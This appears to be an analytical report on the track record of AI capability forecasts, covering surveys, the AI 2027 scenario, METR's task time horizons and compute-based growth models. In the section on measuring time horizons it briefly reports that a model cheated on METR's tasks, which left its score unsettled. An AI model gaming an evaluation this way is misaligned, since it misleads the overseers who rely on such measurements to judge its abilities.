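People who follow AI closely have done much better over one year. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 (*How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, 2025), and OpenAI announced o3, a much stronger model, partway through. The results come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

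| Test | Best score when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is the human experts' level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55%, then 72% after o3 | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 2%, then 24% after o3 | 40% | 41% |

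These forecasters were hardly typical. Most had come through the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. They still greatly underestimated the Cybench score, though their median was almost exactly right on two other tests. OpenAI also raised its models' danger rating from medium to high for helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, which the forecasters had given only a 30% chance of happening.

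A broader group predicted much slower progress. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The institute surveys the same people each time and repeats some questions, so it can track how their views change.

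Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, has compared some of its forecasts with what happened. He predicted that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% at the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists thought. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most of the experts on the panel therefore gave lower numbers than the AI Digest's readers, even though they were asked more than six months later and about a deadline a year further off. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competition programming, Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026, again well above the panel's average. The score was already 53% at the end of 2025.

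LEAP's experts forecast AI's progress on famous maths problems more accurately than the researchers AI Impacts had surveyed, but they still underestimated its speed. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. That is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6% a year over 15 years. The most confident quarter of experts gave at least 81%, and the least confident quarter gave at most 30%. Todd gave a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027, an estimate he calls "woefully off".

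The panel's eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, included forecasts of the *task time horizon*, a measure devised by the research group METR. It is the length of task, judged by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI system completes at a given success rate. When the survey opened, the record at 80% success was an hour and a half. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, so the forecasts had nearly come true before the survey closed. Todd had predicted about six hours, and in October he thought that was on track.

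By then the panellists also expected AI to matter more in the long run. In this wave and nine months earlier, they rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

These changes are modest for a group that had seen AI exceed several of its forecasts. The median expert gave an 80% chance that before 2100 most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. Assuming this would happen, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The institute's definition of AGI was demanding, requiring an AI to outperform 90% of professionals at nearly all the useful non-physical tasks in every desk occupation, at no more than five times the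 cost of human labour. Experts expected AI to reach a time horizon of eight hours at 80% success by 2030, and superforecasters expected it by 2028.

### *AI 2027* and its grading

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), the best-known forecast of fast AI progress, is a month-by-month story of how AI might go from clumsy assistants in 2025 to superintelligence by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had worked at OpenAI, and Scott Alexander is the writer who had graded the researchers' surveys. They chose 2027 because they thought it the most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later. If superintelligence hasn't arrived by 2028, that won't necessarily mean their probabilities were wrong.

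The story *AI 2027* includes many numbers so that people can check it. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares how fast each quantity moved with its pace in the story, where 100% means exactly on schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace at about 65% in February 2026 and revised it to roughly 75% in July as more data came in. At 65%, a change that takes 12 months in the story takes about 18 in reality, and at 75% it takes 16.

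The authors graded their own predictions, and the overall score depends on how they combine the results. They grouped related predictions and averaged the groups. In February, counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they considered this a worse measure.

AI 2027's clearest miss was on coding. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%. The AI 2027 team now thinks it also overestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research in early 2025, so that part of the scenario was behind schedule from the start. Time horizons for coding tasks grew at 104% of the pace in the team's model but only 66% of the pace on its published graph, which contained an error.

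AI 2027's descriptions of how people would use AI in 2025 held up better. It predicted that personal assistants able to order food or check a budget would struggle to attract users, while specialised coding agents would change programming with little public attention. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded both predictions as broadly correct.

Members of the AI Futures Project entered the AI Digest's survey, in which people outside the project set the questions and settled the answers. The project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three members who shared their names placed 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, with Kokotajlo in 41st. Each of the three did worst on a test of coding or AI research, where they had overestimated progress.

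The slower pace pushed the forecast dates later, but newer evidence then moved Kokotajlo back to the original date. In early 2026 his median for AI that could fully automate coding was 2029. By November he wrote that the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, would come in 2027 "after all" (quoted in Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026). The most influential new evidence was METR's finding that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tests was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Outsiders can't check much of this, since Anthropic removed the most important data from the published version.

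### Dates that came and went

Some leaders of AI companies have predicted AGI too early. In an interview, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), Kokotajlo said that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was "too bullish about AGI happening by now", as were a few other people at OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of the leaders' forecasts are still open, however. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) gives their range for human-level AI as 2026 to 2029.

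Experts on the LEAP panel predicted, on average, that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that a "rapid progress" scenario best matched the world. People often compare those dates with this figure, but misread it as a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its own report after a critic pointed this out, according to a discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

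Todd thinks company leaders were only a little too optimistic over the 18 months to October 2026. He writes that someone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done pretty well. An error of up to 12 months is small, but 18 months is three times as long as the leaders predicted. Nobody knows whether the error grows in proportion for longer forecasts. If it does, something leaders expect in five years could take up to 15.

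In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. By the end of the year this was roughly true for programmers but for almost no one else, because the general-purpose assistants released in 2025 had trouble attracting users, as *AI 2027* had predicted.

Enthusiasts outside the companies overshot on tests as well. One predicted that an AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, by the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of graded public forecasts, marks this false and lists a high score of 37.2%. A writer on the blog Planned Obsolescence who entered the AI Digest's survey also found their forecasts of test scores somewhat too high. The State of AI Report (2026), in which investors make yearly predictions about AI research, business and politics, counted two hits,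 five partial hits and three misses among its ten from 2025.

These errors show that forecasters have not always underestimated AI progress, but they are smaller than the underestimates. The AI Digest's forecasters overestimated the SWE-bench score by seven percentage points. In contrast, AI reached the FrontierMath score that Todd had expected at the end of 2026 a year early, and a Millennium problem was solved 28 years before the researchers' median forecast.

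### The few tests that span five years

Apart from the 2016 survey, the main test over this length of time is one person's essay, Kokotajlo's "What 2026 Looks Like". Published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, it describes year by year how he thought AI would develop. He expected chatbots to become popular and companies to earn back their training costs. He predicted that by 2025 simply making models bigger would be out of fashion, and developers would have them work for longer before answering, often with several copies checking each other. That is a fair description of what happened. He also predicted that AI assistants would arrive properly in 2026.

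In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a reader graded 35 predictions from the sections on 2022 to 2024. Nineteen were right, nine were partly right or unclear, and seven were wrong. The share graded fully right fell from seven of nine for 2022 to five of ten for 2023 and seven of 16 for 2024, which is roughly what one would expect when each year of the story builds on the last. The counts are rough because the reader spent about an hour on the grading and relied mostly on intuition.

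Kokotajlo's technical predictions seemed to the reader more accurate than his social ones, and if anything he underestimated the technology. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* points out that the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, when he had predicted mid-2024, and that an AI played the negotiation game Diplomacy well in 2022, when he had predicted 2025. He expected new chip factories to end the shortage by 2024, but they did not. He also expected a flood of AI propaganda to split Americans into separate online worlds, and told Collier that he was probably wrong about that.

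The essay's record is impressive, but people returned to it because it looked prescient, and nobody has collected the other forecasts from that year. The expert panel behind AI100, a study of AI that reports every five years, concluded in 2026 that few people had predicted, even five years earlier, where AI would be (Smith, 2026, *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*).

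The next XPT questions come due in 2030, eight years after the forecasters answered them. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance, and the domain experts 9%.

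## Why do forecasts of AI capabilities miss, and why do experts disagree?

AI forecasts miss for reasons that range from simple arithmetic to the secrecy of AI companies. Most of these reasons lead forecasters to predict slower progress than occurs, which fits the record since 2022, but some lead them to predict faster progress.

### Reading exponential growth as a straight line

Todd blames part of his own error on arithmetic. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% on a test is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. He had been treating the rise from 2% to 4% more like a rise from 10% to 12%. This mistake causes larger errors in longer forecasts. If a score has just gone from 2% to 4% in a year, adding two points a year gives 12% four years later, while doubling every year gives 64%.

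The error of extrapolating in a straight line is most tempting when AI can barely do a task, because the early part of an exponential curve looks flat. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) gives the examples of robotics and remote office work, where AI systems were still so poor that a straight line through their results might have put success decades or even centuries away.

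A score cannot keep doubling past 100%, so the curve eventually flattens into an S shape, and forecasters also have to guess where it will flatten. Some respondents to AI Digest's survey argued that scores climb very quickly on the steep part of the S, so they expected about 90% on SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair test, by the end of 2025. The result was 81%, and Epoch AI could not fully explain the shortfall. Faulty questions probably made up only 5 to 10% of the test, and 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model.

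Small errors in estimating the speed of progress also grow into large errors over time. A quantity that doubles every six months grows about 1,000-fold in five years, while one that doubles every five months grows about 4,000-fold. After ten years, the second has grown 16 times as much as the first. For this reason, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz warns in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) against plans that work only if AI transforms the world in 2027 or only if it doesn't.

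### Expecting the old pace to return

AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster pace would last. Todd often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. This sensibly limited his worst error, but meant he would miss whichever trend continued. Progress stayed on the faster trend, so these forecasts were too low. He thinks he also gave too little weight to a further speed-up. He had corrected these mistakes by the end of 2025 and says his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

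Forecasters have good reason to expect fast growth to slow down, because it usually does. The XPT's forecasters lost accuracy on hydrogen and carbon removal by expecting too much progress. But expecting a slowdown has made AI forecasts less accurate, because AI's growth has gone on for so long. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 60% of AI researchers said progress in their own area had been faster in the second half of their time in the field, and only 17% said it had been faster in the first.

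Some forecasters never looked at the trend. The AI Digest's forecasters underestimated the score on the hacking test Cybench by about 20 percentage points. Epoch AI read explanations from a few dozen of them, and several had argued that the test was hard without working out what that implied for the score.

### Tests that stop measuring

Leading AI tests often saturate within two years of release, according to Sarma and colleagues. A test is saturated when the best models score so near the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. When researchers introduced MMLU, a test made up of exam questions, in 2020, GPT-3 scored about 43% and human experts about 90%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and many leading models then scored in the high 80s.

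This is a serious problem for anyone forecasting five to ten years ahead, because scores on the test will probably approach the maximum long before the forecast comes due. In 2025 Todd predicted that the best score on FrontierMath would be 97% in 2030. It had reached 94% by September 2026, so we will learn very little from the question about AI progress between then and 2030.

Test questions can also end up in a model's training data, because developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet. Sarma and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers removed answer options from MMLU questions and asked GPT-4 to supply them. It got them right 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the questions before. This *contamination* misleads forecasters by exaggerating progress, whereas saturation hides it.

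Companies can also make their models look better than they are. Meta entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick on a public leaderboard, and it differed substantially from the version Meta released. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems didn't know this until the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. OpenAI's access doesn't prove that it trained its models on the answers. AI has since solved hundreds of open maths problems, which have no answer key to leak, so the rising maths scores evidently reflected real ability.

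A sound test can still be a poor measure of useful work. RE-Bench measures AI research skills with well-defined tasks that give quick feedback, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. Epoch AI therefore cautions that a high RE-Bench score does not mean AI can automate AI research. The AI Digest's forecasters predicted the score almost exactly, but they could not infer from it how much of a researcher's job AI could do.

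One old forecast succeeded partly because it used a good measure. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) describes a 1995 textbook that plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. Chess ratings have no maximum, because they depend on results against opponents. A 100-point lead also gives about the same advantage at any level, so extending a straight line through the ratings avoids Todd's mistake. Most early AI forecasters chose vaguer targets, such as machine intelligence in general, which nobody knew how to measure, and they did badly.

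### Bottlenecks and sudden jumps

AI can also advance suddenly because it needs several inputs at once. Dafoe illustrates this with a formula in which progress equals the smallest of three inputs:

progress = min(*X*, *Y*, *Z*)

Suppose *X* is the quality of the algorithms, *Y* is computing power and *Z* is data.

| Situation | *X* | *Y* | *Z* | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only data is available | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
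| Computing power arrives | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Better algorithms arrive | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first two rows, the data is what Dafoe calls an *overhang*, a reserve that has no effect until the missing inputs arrive. Better algorithms then remove the last bottleneck, and progress jumps from 0 to 1. A forecaster who had watched only the results would have been surprised by the jump, while one who had watched only computing power would have expected the advance too early.

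Dafoe's historical example is the aeroplane, which had to wait for a good enough engine. In 2018 he also suggested that digitised science textbooks and the rest of the internet might be an overhang for AI. Language models have since drawn heavily on this material. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that they will use up the stock of high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032. If nothing replaces it, data will become the bottleneck, and forecasts that extend today's progress could overestimate how fast AI will advance.

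The formula exaggerates how rigid the limits are. Erdil points out that a developer can make up for a weaker algorithm with more computing power, so the scarcest input needn't stop progress. Still, he expects many sudden gains over a decade, and cites as an example the improvement in maths when developers let models work longer before answering.

Some apparent jumps in capability come from how answers are scored. Sarma and colleagues describe research on abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as language models grew. When the researchers measured how much probability a model gave to the correct answer, instead of marking each answer right or wrong, most of the jumps turned into smooth improvement. For example, if a problem takes ten steps and one mistake ruins the answer, a model that gets each step right 70% of the time will solve about 3% of such problems (0.7¹⁰). At 90% per step, it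 will solve about 35% (0.9¹⁰). Tracking the success rate for each step would have given forecasters much more warning.

### What outsiders cannot see

AI companies often have models that most outsiders can't test, as with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A forecaster who judges progress by the best public model therefore underestimates current capabilities. Companies also keep secret some improvements to their algorithms and most of their data on how much AI is speeding up their own research.

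Even researchers invited into an AI company can publish only part of what they learn. Four researchers from METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and then reported that AI had sped up the company's progress. According to Mother Jones, Anthropic removed evidence from the report, and Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said this evidence was proprietary and could have helped competitors. A sceptic complained that the report was "missing too much", and Ajeya Cotra of METR, who is very worried about rapid progress, agreed that the debate urgently needs better evidence.

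Company leaders can see unreleased models, which may help explain why Todd found their short-term predictions only slightly too optimistic, while most other people expected slower progress than occurred. But leaders also have commercial reasons to sound optimistic, so it is hard to tell how much their inside knowledge helped.

Forecasters can also misjudge what companies will disclose. Many of the AI Digest's forecasters expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on Cybench, because good results at hacking would invite scrutiny, but the companies reported them anyway. Mowshowitz thinks outsiders have also ignored plenty of public information. He argues that people who changed their forecasts only after METR's report should have done so months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing their internal pace.

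Secrecy can't explain the largest misses. Seeing a model six months early improves a forecast by only about six months, but AI solved a Millennium Prize problem 28 years before the median date the researchers forecast. Hidden data would matter far more to a ten-year forecast if it showed that progress was accelerating.

### How wording changes the date

In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked one group when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and the median answer was 2047. They asked another group about every *occupation*, and the median was 2116. Both groups were asked to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

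A gap of 69 years makes little sense, because occupations are largely made up of tasks, and if machines could do every task better and more cheaply, it seems they could do every occupation too. Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, which also appeared in their 2016 and 2022 surveys, but they note two differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And before answering the question about occupations, people had to estimate when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, then name an occupation that would be among the last. Thinking about a job that is so hard to automate may well have led them to choose a later date.

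The form of the question also affects the answers. Half the researchers received fixed probabilities, such as 50%, and gave the number of years until AI reached each one. The other half received fixed numbers of years and gave probabilities. For all tasks, the first group put even odds 17 years away, and the second group put them 34 years away. This difference is larger than the 13-year change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The wording didn't cause that change, though, since both surveys used both forms, and the change was statistically significant among people who received fixed probabilities.

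In ordinary debate people often don't say which milestone they mean. Mowshowitz points out that "timelines" can refer to several, and AI that can fully automate AI research may arrive before AI that can do every task on a computer.

### One large miss or many?

Forecasters disagree about what the run of underestimates means. One view is that starting from a base rate and adjusting it slightly works in most other fields but fails for AI. On this view, people forecast AI better when they reason from a big idea, such as *scaling laws*, the finding that models improve predictably as developers use more computing power and data.

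Erdil also argues against judging future AI by what AI can do now. He reproduces a table of what AI could and couldn't do from a 2016 article by the AI researcher Andrew Ng. The table doesn't mention answering questions, making images, programming or mathematics, the abilities that seemed most important by 2025. An influential 2013 study of automation assumed that computers could do only what programmers could write rules for, but neural networks then learned many tasks without such rules. Erdil thinks extending trends works well for tasks AI can already do to some degree. For tasks it can't yet do, he prefers to estimate their difficulty from first principles, for example from how much computing the human brain uses.

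The opposing view is that forecasters made a single mistake that affected many questions. If twenty achievements each have a 10% chance of happening and are independent, the chance that all twenty happen is 0.1²⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. If they all depend on a single cause, such as whether language models keep improving, they happen together one time in ten. In that one case, a forecaster who correctly gave each achievement a 10% chance would appear to have been badly wrong on all twenty.

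Real questions fall somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 20% chance of fast progress, and each achievement has a 50% chance of happening if progress is fast and no chance otherwise. Each still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least ten of the twenty happen is about 12%, compared with about 1 in 140,000 if they were independent. Results on different AI tests seem to share causes. Epoch AI reports that models' scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld, a test of using a computer, closely track their scores on coding and AI research tests.

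Correlation can explain many misses made at the same time, but it explains repeated misses less well. The XPT's forecasters underestimated AI in 2022. Most of the LEAP panellists whose forecasts Todd checked also underestimated it in 2025, when they could already see how wrong people had been about language models. Correlation also doesn't justify probabilities far below 10%, such as the superforecasters' 2.3% for gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad.

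The evidence for the big-idea method is not strong either. In the AI Digest's survey, forecasters who expected AI to beat people at every task by 2030 predicted the 2025 results slightly worse than those who expected it later, though the difference could easily be chance. One year is a short test, and extrapolating simple trends may be enough over that period. But successful forecasts can be correlated too. If twenty questions all depend on the same underlying question, people who believed in scaling and got them right have made only one correct prediction.

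First-principles estimates are also very sensitive to their assumptions. Erdil estimates the chance that developers will find an algorithm as good as the brain's by 2030. He assumes the search could take up to 10⁴⁵ operations, with each tenfold increase in computation equally likely to produce the algorithm. If developers have used up to 10³⁰ so far, 15 tenfold increases remain, and he expects three by 2030. That gives a 20% chance, which he halves to 10% in case the model is wrong. If the upper limit were 10³⁶, the chance would be 50% before halving. Erdil adds that the true probability could be well above 10%, because more computing power can make up for a worse algorithm.

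The record so far suggests that many forecasters chose a poor base rate. AI had never solved a Millennium problem before 2026, which made a solution look remote, but its scores on hard maths tests were rising fast. Both facts came from past data, and the rising scores turned out to be the better guide. This is a reason to move forecasts somewhat earlier than "no change" would imply, but not to assume that every future forecast will be too slow, especially now that many forecasters have adjusted to the faster pace.

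### Why people with the same evidence disagree

Better definitions would remove only some of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, working in the same organisation with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* attributes about half of the variation in its experts' forecasts to disagreement between them and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty, so much uncertainty would remain even if we knew which expert to trust. Superforecasters also disagree widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, their median forecasts for a hard competition-programming test were low, but a quarter of them expected a score of at least 60% by 2030.

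Experts disagree partly because they can accept the same test scores but interpret them differently. Epoch AI gives the example of Erdil and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. At the time of the exchange it cites, Lifland expected artificial general intelligence around 2031, while Erdil thought it was several decades away. An important difference was how far each trusted tests as a guide to progress towards AI that could do everything people do. This is hard to settle because AI's abilities are uneven. Sarma and colleagues point out that an AI that beats people in 80% of subjects could be close to general intelligence or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%.

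The main *crux*, a question whose answer would greatly change the forecasts of one side or the other, is whether more computing power and data will be enough. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that language models can't reach human-level intelligence because they don't understand the physical world and can't plan. Others see no reason for scaling to stop working.

Forecasters who start with different views can still disagree widely after they all respond correctly to new evidence. Suppose one forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that scaling is enough, and another thinks there is a 5% chance. Both then see a result that is four times as likely if scaling is enough as if it isn't. The first should move to 80% and the second to about 17%. If the result is equally likely either way, neither should move. This is often true of higher test scores, because both sides expect scores to keep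 rising.

Forecasters also differ in how far they trust their own models. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed* (January 2026), a member of the AI Futures Project explains that in April 2025 two versions of the group's model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers. The forecaster's own median was 2030, because the model might have been flawed or missing something. The forecaster's median for general intelligence moved from 2031 that April to 2033 in July and 2035 in November, partly because the group had corrected or rebuilt its models. Two people could therefore use the same data and model and still publish dates several years apart.

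Sarma and colleagues think the most useful evidence would be whether larger models do well on tasks that are really new to them. Todd had expected a bigger gap between solving maths problems with known answers and producing new insights, but AI's solutions to open problems proved him wrong. But mathematicians can check a proof by computer, and no comparable check exists for a business plan or a military strategy, so people who agree about AI's record in mathematics can still disagree about how soon it will be as good at business and military planning.

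## How reliable are trend lines and growth models over five to ten years?

A forecaster can also calculate a date instead of asking people for one. The simplest method is to extend a measured trend, which the XPT's median forecasters failed to beat. More complex methods model the causes of progress, such as the computing power developers can afford and the research that AI does on itself. Forecasters who use similar data get fairly similar results from these methods over a year or two, but over five to ten years, small differences in the inputs produce very large differences in the results.

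### Measuring the task time horizon

The trend that forecasters extend most often is METR's task time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages their successful times to get the length of each task. An AI agent then attempts every task six times. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR fits a curve to the results, which shows how the agent's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The curve has roughly this form:

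*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *k* sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, *h* was about 17.4 hours and the agent succeeded 80% of the time at 3.1 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Those figures imply that *k* is about 0.8. On the same curve, the agent would succeed 99% of the time on tasks of about three and a half minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, but the calculation suggests that someone who can't tolerate mistakes could rely on the agent only for tasks far shorter than 17 hours.

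*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) first reported that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) remeasured 14 models on a larger set of 228 tasks. Growth over the whole period looked the same as before, with a doubling every 196 days, but recent growth was much faster, with a doubling every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. By October 2026, METR's data gave a doubling time of 129 days since 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days.

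Some of the apparent speed-up came from the new tasks. On the old set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new set lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated how long the others take.

The test can no longer reliably measure the strongest models. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and only five of the tasks take people that long. In June 2026 METR couldn't settle on a figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated. Metavert gives the model's time horizon as about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if runs with cheating are excluded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. If the horizon doubles every 129 days, the gap between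 the lowest and highest figures equals about 19 months of progress.

### What the doubling time does to a long forecast

If a quantity doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/*d*) in *m* months. The first published doubling time was seven months, and recent estimates are close to four.

| Doubling time | Growth in five years | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Seven months | 380-fold | 145,000-fold |
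| Four months | 33,000-fold | 1.1 billion-fold |
| Gap between the two | 86-fold | 7,400-fold |

Even a single trend gives a wide range of forecasts. If the doubling time stays constant, its confidence interval of 104 to 158 days implies growth of between 3,000-fold and 193,000-fold in five years.

The larger numbers are also hard to interpret. Starting from 16 hours, 380-fold growth gives a task that would take one person about three working years, and 33,000-fold growth gives one that would take about 260. METR counts only coherent tasks that nobody could easily split up, so a thousand one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks. It is not obvious what a single task of 260 working years would be, or how METR would time a person doing it.

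The assumed growth rate affects forecast dates much less than forecast capability levels. Going from 16-hour tasks to tasks that take a working year of 2,000 hours requires about seven doublings, which take 28 months at the faster pace of one every four months and 49 months at the slower pace of one every seven. Planners therefore get a far more useful answer by asking when AI will pass a given threshold than by asking how capable it will be in 2036.

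A trend line only helps if the planner knows which threshold matters. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say they don't know what time horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Each tenfold increase in the threshold delays the forecast date by 13 to 23 months.

They also disagree with other forecasters about the shape of the curve. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, then after three doublings the curve is only about five weeks ahead of an ordinary exponential, far too small a difference for METR to detect. After 40 months, the ordinary exponential has grown about 1,000-fold and the accelerating curve has gone to infinity. METR found in March 2025 that an exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a curve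 that goes to infinity. It rejected an S-shaped curve because it had seen no slowdown, but the early part of an S-curve also looks exponential, so the data can't rule out a later slowdown.

Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argues that METR's original trend reveals little about AGI, although many people read the trend as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can score the answers. Most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and unwritten goals, and AI agents do worse on tasks with these features.

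The effect on forecasts depends on whether the gap stays constant. If AI's horizon on messy work is always 100 times shorter, the trend still holds, but the forecast date moves back by 27 months at the faster pace or 47 at the slower. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, at very different levels, which is some evidence for a constant gap. But researchers can find such trends only where they can score the results. If AI improves more slowly at work that is hard to check, the gap will widen every year, and a ten-year forecast for that work could be wrong by decades.

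### Forecasts based on computing power

Before METR began measuring time horizons, the most influential models were based on computing power. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report on "biological anchors" for forecasting transformative AI in Karnofsky's narrower sense. She first estimated how much computation developers would need to train such an AI with 2020 methods, using nature as a guide. A human brain performs very roughly 10²⁴ operations between birth and adulthood, and all the nervous systems in evolutionary history performed perhaps 10⁴¹. Other anchors lay in between, such as the computation needed to train a neural network about as powerful as a brain.

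Cotra gave each anchor a weight. She then projected how much computation a developer could afford each year, as chips became cheaper and budgets grew, and how far better algorithms would reduce the amount needed. The forecast date was the first year in which a developer could afford the computation needed. In 2022, Cotra moved her median from around 2050 to about 2040.

The least accurate input was algorithmic progress. Cotra had assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated a halving about every eight months. Over ten years, that rate would cut the requirement about 33,000-fold, compared with 16-fold if it halved every two and a half years.

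The anchors differ by 17 powers of ten, and nothing since 2020 has shown which one was right. But faster growth has made the choice of anchor matter less. On Cotra's assumptions, affordable computation, adjusted for better algorithms, grew about tenfold every two and a half years, so an anchor 1,000 times too low would make the forecast date nearly eight years too early. At the early-2020s pace of roughly tenfold a year, the same error would make it about three years too early.

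Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, estimates in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) how long AI will take to go from being able to do 20% of the economy's mental work to being able to do all of it. In the simplest version, the answer depends on how much more effective computation (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) is needed and how fast it grows. If the last 80% requires 10,000 times as much, and effective computation grows tenfold a year, the transition takes four years.

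Davidson's model then lets progress speed up. An AI that can do 20% of mental work attracts investment, which buys more chips, and it takes over some of the research on chips and algorithms. Each gain therefore makes the next one come sooner, and Davidson's central estimate for going from 20% to 100% of mental work was about three years. By 2026 there was good evidence that AI was speeding up AI research. The size of the gap between 20% and 100% is still a guess, though, because nobody has measured what share of the economy's mental work AI can do.

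Sarma and colleagues say that no one has independently validated these models, although the models increasingly influence expectations and investment. They want outsiders to challenge the main assumptions, publish how much the results change when the inputs change, and compare predictions with outcomes, as climate modellers and economic forecasters do.

### When AI does the research

Economists' models of research show what the feedback depends on. A common version is:

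growth rate of software = *c* × (research effort)^*λ* × (software level)^(−*β*)

The software level is how much capability developers get from a given amount of computing power, and *c* is a constant. The exponent *λ* (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate work or get in each other's way. The exponent *β* (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

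While people do the research, companies can keep progress steady by hiring more of them. Suppose AI takes over. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so effort rises in proportion to the software level. Replacing effort with the software level in the equation gives:

growth rate of software = constant × (software level)^(*λ* − *β*)

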